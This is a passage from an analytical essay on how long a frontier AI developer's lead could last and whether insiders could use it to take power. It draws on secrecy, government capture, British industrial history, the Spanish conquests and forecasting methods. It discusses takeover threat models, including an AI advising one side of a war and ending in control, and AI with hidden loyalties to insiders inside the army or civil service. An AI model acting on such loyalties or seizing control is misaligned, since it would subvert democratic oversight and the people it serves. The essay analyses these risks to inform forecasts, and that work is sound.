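Davidson's worry about repeated splits gives members a reason not to join a winning bloc. If each bare majority excluded the rest, seven splits would reduce 100 equal partners to two. Anyone who expected this would prefer that no bloc exclude the others.

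Davidson gives four reasons why this fear might not prevent such a bloc. Members may share an ideology, or a government may be able to stop its own regions from leaving. Members might also accept the risk, just as people who stage coups accept that they are setting a precedent for their own removal. Finally, they might use AI to make promises they could not later break, though nobody has shown how this would work between governments. Davidson finds the first two reasons more convincing.

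### What secrecy changes

Secrecy makes each of the four conditions harder to meet.

| Condition | If the leader sells its best AI | If the leader keeps it private |
|---|---|---|
| Others see the rise | Anyone can test the model | They depend on leaks, inspectors and clues such as chip purchases |
| They believe the threat | A tester can demonstrate what the model does | The leader can deny what a few witnesses say |
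| They can combine their strength | They can use the same model | They have weaker AI, and each may know a different part of the story |
| They have time | They can start at release | They can start only when someone finds out |

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A government that needed only three days to act, as in June, would still have been more than six weeks late unless an employee or outside tester had warned it.

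Secrecy also has drawbacks for the leader. A company that hoards its AI forgoes customers who would object if a government shut the company down. If a secret project is discovered, the concealment suggests bad intentions, which on Walt's theory makes others more likely to combine against the leader. Rivals who can't see what a leader has may also assume the worst and attack a project that was harmless. Secrecy is therefore most useful to someone who needs only a short time and expects to win before anyone finds out.

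### If the leader captures the government

The argument that a government can check a company assumes the two remain separate. If a company's executives took control of the government, or a president took control of the company, they would control the inspectors, police and export controls that might have stopped them. They could then use these against other AI companies, which might otherwise have helped the opposition.

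The remaining opponents at home would be courts, legislators, local governments, parts of the army and the public. Together they might be much stronger than the plotters, but they would have to coordinate without the institution that normally organises a national response.

Once the insiders had captured a country, other states would find it harder to stop them. The insiders would command an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre could start a war. Some governments would depend on that country for trade or protection, and Levy and Thompson's findings about sea powers suggest that many would rather stay on good terms with it.

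A government can also lose its independence without a coup. Officials who decide which companies may use a model, as they did in June, gain influence they would lose if everyone had access. They might still restrain the model's developer, but they would have less reason to end its advantage over the public.

Opponents would be better placed if several of them had already examined the AI for themselves. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, it let the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test the model's safeguards. The British testers don't report to the American government, so they could warn other countries even if that government had changed sides. But they had access because Anthropic gave it to them, and people who planned to misuse a later model could choose not to invite them.

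## Which past cases to use in a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that an AI lead will last more than a year. In three of Bostrom's six Cold War races, the second country took more than a year to catch up, which suggests 50 percent. But none of the 18 models that have topped Epoch AI's index since March 2023 stayed there for a year, which suggests a chance close to zero. Both counts are correct, and the forecaster could reasonably compare an AI lead with either group.

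A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Any event belongs to many such sets, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a forum discussion, gives the example of meeting a bear, which belongs both to land mammals, most of which are harmless, and to predators, most of which are not.

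The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects all the main views of probability. People usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens, but in his view it also affects those who define it as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the estimate an opinion.

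According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing which past cases to use for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them give accurate predictions, but nobody can do that for the first company to automate AI research.

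### Secrets and frontier models

Past AI leads involve the same technology, often the same companies, and rivals who are still competing. But they are leads between released models, and for most of that time AI did little of the research behind newer models. A forecaster who relies on them assumes that secrecy and automated research won't affect future leads much.

Weapons and industrial secrets are a closer match for the secrecy of an insider AI advantage. Mansfield found that rivals took about a year to learn how something worked, which suggests that a one-year lead is not unusual but is not secure either. The Cold War count suggests about the same, but all six races were between the same two countries, so they are closer to one rivalry observed six times than to six separate tests.

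### Britain's industrial lead

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial technology at home. Between 1695 and 1799, Parliament passed about ten laws against the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. According to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*, a textbook chapter, the ban on skilled workers leaving ended in 1825 and the ban on exporting textile machinery ended in 1843.

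Many people ignored the law. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement". One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, recalled that customs officers in Boston asked how he had got out of England with his cutlery tools. He answered with a line of satirical verse that excused false oaths, and they laughed and wrote it down. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

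The contradiction was greatest after 1825, when workers could leave Britain but many machines still couldn't be exported. In *Exportation of Machinery*, Hansard's record of an 1826 debate, a member of Parliament complained that manufacturers had £20,000 of orders they couldn't fill, while skilled artisans left every day to build the same machines abroad. *Artisans Abroad* (2023), a Society for the Study of Labour History notice of a book by Fabrice Bensimon, says thousands of British workers moved to the continent between 1815 and 1870 and worked in textiles, iron, engineering and railways.

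Britain's experience suggests that a leader can't keep its technology secret. But figures in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* show that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose throughout this period.

| Share of world manufacturing output | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
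| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Britain started with a smaller share than Germany and multiplied it by 12 in 130 years. Its share was still rising decades after it stopped trying to keep its machines in the country. Foreigners could get a British machine, or a mechanic who knew how to build one, much sooner than they could build a whole industry around it.

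Britain's lead eventually faded. A different set of figures, collected by Fordham University, puts Britain's share of world industrial production at 31.8 percent in 1870 and 14.0 percent in 1913. The level differs between the two sources, but both show the decline. British production roughly doubled between those dates, but Britain lost its lead because other countries grew faster.

Britain's industrial lead supports the idea that an AI developer could keep a long lead, if chips and data centres are as hard to copy as British industry was. It gives much less support to the idea that a few insiders could benefit, because thousands of competing firms shared Britain's lead and no mill owner could have used it against the British government.

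According to the blog post on export controls, the technology was also at first mostly in the heads of individual artisans, then in small specialised teams, and finally in machine tools, but the government was slow to change what it controlled. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it guarded its model weights closely while its research methods became more valuable.

### Conquests by small groups

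In 2014, a commenter in a discussion hosted by KatjaGrace proposed the Spanish conquests in America as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. In a later essay, Kokotajlo used three such conquests as evidence that a small AI-led force could take over much of the world.

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and defeated an empire of several million people in about two years.
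- Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured its ruler at their first meeting, though Spain took until 1572 to dominate the region completely.
- Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the capture of the Indian Ocean's main trading ports in 1506. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and had largely carried out the plan by 1513.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons alone explain the European conquests. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience with this kind of conquest and their opponents didn't. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa.

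Historians give much more of the credit to local allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors. Library Journal's review of Stefan Rinke's *Conquistadors and Aztecs* reports his view that Cortés couldn't have taken the city without such allies, who had their own reasons to overthrow the Aztecs. Publishers Weekly's review of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war.

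Restall gives five causes of the Spanish conquest, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. First, disease killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. Second, the Aztecs' subjects had no shared identity to unite them. Third, steel swords gave the Spanish an advantage, though guns mattered less and Indigenous people soon had them too. Fourth, the Spanish fought to kill while the Aztecs often fought to take captives, and the defenders had homes and families to protect. Fifth, the conquest was part of a wider age of expanding empires, including those of the Aztecs and Incas.

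*Conquerors* (Imperial & Global Forum, 2016), a review of Roger Crowley's book on the Portuguese, points out that disease doesn't explain Afonso's success. *Myths of military revolution* (Sharman, 2018) argues that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution depended on local support and, above all, on deference to powerful non-Western states, and this explanation covers Afonso too. He took ports and left the large land empires alone, so his success is weaker evidence than the other two cases that a small force can conquer a much stronger opponent.

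Kokotajlo replies that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in control when the war ended. That is a fair reply to anyone who says the Spanish didn't really win. They did end up in charge, and later broke their treaties with the people who had helped them.

But if allies did most of the fighting, as the historians argue, the precedent implies that a small group of AI insiders would need a divided society and many people who expect to gain from helping them. They would also need time, since Cortés took about two years and Afonso about seven, far longer than the 15-week lead that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview.

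### Coups and changes in the growth rate

Coups are the closest match for insiders who want to take over their own government. About half of the attempts Singh studied succeeded, but that figure comes mostly from poor countries and leaves out abandoned plots. The rate for rich democracies would be far lower. Coup data don't show how long a technological lead lasts, so a forecaster can use them only to estimate the chance of success once a group has an advantage.

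The economist Robin Hanson suggests a much broader class of past cases. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grew at a fairly steady rate. In his rough figures, output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the start of farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 280 times as fast in the first transition and 60 times as fast in the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

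Faster economic growth would make a short lead much more valuable. If two economies follow the same path six months apart, the one in front is about 2 percent larger when output doubles every 15 years, but four times as large when output doubles every three months.

The transitions to farming and to industry are very little evidence for a third, and estimates of hunter-gatherer output are largely guesswork. Neither transition put one group in control of the world. Farming began independently in several regions, and Britain's industrial lead faded. Britain's case also belongs to the class of national industrial leads, so a forecaster who uses both classes risks counting it twice.

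### What the record leaves out

Secrets that nobody exposed are missing from every list of secrets. Suppose there were 100 secrets, of which 60 came out within a year, 20 came out later and 20 never did. A historian would know of only 80 and would find that 25 percent of those lasted more than a year, while the true figure for all 100 is 40 percent.

We have a complete record of British public-key cryptography only because the government chose to reveal the work in 1997. By then the secret was more than 20 years old, but the lead had ended within a few years, so a secret can last much longer than the lead it provides. Some secrets still missing from the historical record may have lasted because rivals already had something as good, or because nobody wanted them. Their absence therefore probably makes leads look shorter than they were, but by less than the arithmetic implies.

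Famous cases can overstate the advantage, because people remember silk, the atomic bomb and Cortés for their unusual results. Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and answers that three great conquerors from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence. He adds that the conquistadors didn't have many failures to offset these successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. He also says that he predicted a third example from the first two and found Afonso by looking for one.

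That makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't give a success rate, because other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. If Pizarro learned from Cortés, the three successes also aren't independent.

Few of the cases involve a private firm with a technology that nobody else has. Governments ran the weapons projects, and Mansfield's firms made ordinary products. The conquistadors resemble a private firm in some ways, since Cortés acted against his governor's orders and most of Spain took no part. The English East India Company is a closer match. It won control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century, and by the 1790s it was richer than any other power in India. But its rise took decades, relied heavily on Indian bankers and soldiers, and had the support of the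 Royal Navy. The Company's history is therefore stronger evidence that a company can acquire the powers of a state than that a technological secret would let it do so quickly.

### Whether to shorten past leads when progress is faster

A four-year lead in the 1940s might correspond to a much shorter lead in a period of faster progress. Kokotajlo made this kind of conversion in 2019. It is a reasonable way to estimate how much advantage a lead gives, but not how long the lead will last. A lead's duration depends on how fast rivals catch up, which may not change in proportion to the pace of progress.

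Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up only a little because he thinks people and their institutions will be much the same. Agarwal and Gort's data give some reason to doubt this. Competitors entered new markets about ten times as fast by the late twentieth century as at its start, although people were much the same and economic growth didn't become ten times as fast. The speed at which technology spreads can therefore change a great deal without a similar change in overall progress.

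Adjusting each part of a past delay separately makes more sense than dividing the whole delay by one number. Suppose a rival once needed four years to catch up: one year for the secret to get out, one year of research and two years to build factories. AI then makes the rival's research ten times as fast. If nothing else changes, the delay falls to 3.1 years. For software, which needs no factories, it falls from two years to 1.1. Dividing the original four years by ten would give less than five months, which is too short in both cases.

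The forecaster also has to decide whether "more than a year" means a calendar year or a year's worth of progress at the past pace. The 98-day lead of OpenAI's o1 fell far short of a calendar year. But Davidson and Houlden's median implies that progress would be roughly four times as fast just after a company automates its research. At four times the past pace, a 98-day lead would contain 392 days' worth of progress, which is more than a year by the second definition.

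### Why two forecasters can agree on history and disagree about AI

A forecaster who can't choose one class can combine several by giving each a weight. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, two forecasters agree on how often leads in each class last more than a calendar year, but disagree about which class AI most resembles.

| Reference class | Chance of lasting over a year | Forecaster A's weight | Forecaster B's weight |
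|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI leads so far | 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Secret weapons and industrial secrets | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| National industrial leads like Britain's | 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Combined forecast** | | **26%** | **54%** |

Forecaster A's result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 80, or 26 percent. Forecaster B weights the same three percentages differently and gets 54 percent.

The two forecasts differ only because a weight of 0.4 moves from the first class to the third. More historical research would do little to close the gap. If historians showed that leads like Britain's lasted more than a year in every case, A's forecast would rise by 2 points, to 28 percent, and B's by 10, to 64 percent, which would widen the gap by 8 points.

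The weights depend on beliefs about how AI works. B gives a high weight to leads like Britain's because B thinks an AI lead can compound through self-improvement or investment in chips. A thinks rivals will keep catching up as they have so far. New evidence about AI can therefore change the weights even if there is no new evidence about the past cases.

Suppose the leader's advantage over its nearest rival grows for two model generations in a row. For illustration, say the chance of seeing this is 10 percent if AI leads continue as before, 20 percent if they behave like ordinary secrets, and 60 percent if they behave like Britain's. Each forecaster multiplies the old weights by these chances and rescales them to add up to one. A's weights become one third each, which raises A's forecast from 26 to 43 percent. B's forecast rises from 54 to 70 percent. The two forecasters still disagree by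 27 points, so it would take several such observations to bring their forecasts close together.

### A procedure

A forecaster who doesn't want to invent a full set of weights can start from the closest class of past cases and adjust for one difference at a time. Which class is closest depends on the question. For a forecast of how long a calendar lead will last, the closest class is the record of frontier AI leads, because the technology and competitors are the most similar. The forecaster should give a reason for each adjustment and say in advance what would reverse it.

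| Difference from past AI leads | Effect on the chance of a long lead | What would reverse the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps its best model private | Raises it, because rivals can't study or copy the model's answers | Rivals match private models as quickly as they match released ones |
| AI does much of the research | Raises it, if the leader gets more help than the follower | The follower's research speeds up by as much, or a shortage of chips holds back both |
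| Fewer people know the secrets | Raises it, because staff who leave take less with them | A rival steals the weights or the main research methods |
| Governments are watching more closely | Lowers it, because they can force a company to stop or share | Officials take over the leading project and keep others out |

Odds are convenient for this because multiplying them can't produce a chance above 100 percent. For example, a starting chance of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. If the forecaster thinks private models double the odds, they become 2 to 9, or 18 percent. If automated research doubles them again, they become 4 to 9, or 31 percent. If government attention halves them, the forecast returns to 18 percent. If AI then turns out to help the follower as much as the leader, the forecaster removes the doubling for automated research and is back at 10 percent. These multipliers are guesses,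 but stating each one separately lets critics dispute them individually.

The main danger is counting the same reason twice. A forecaster who has already given leads like Britain's a high weight because AI leads compound shouldn't raise the odds again for automated research. The adjustments in the table also overlap, since a company that automates its research will usually have fewer people who know its secrets.

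A forecast of whether insiders could seize a government should start instead from coup attempts in rich democracies, the nearest past cases, which make the starting probability very low. AI loyal to the insiders in the army or the civil service would be a reason to raise it sharply. The forecaster could lower it again if independent auditors are shown to detect hidden loyalties reliably, provided the government lets them inspect the systems.
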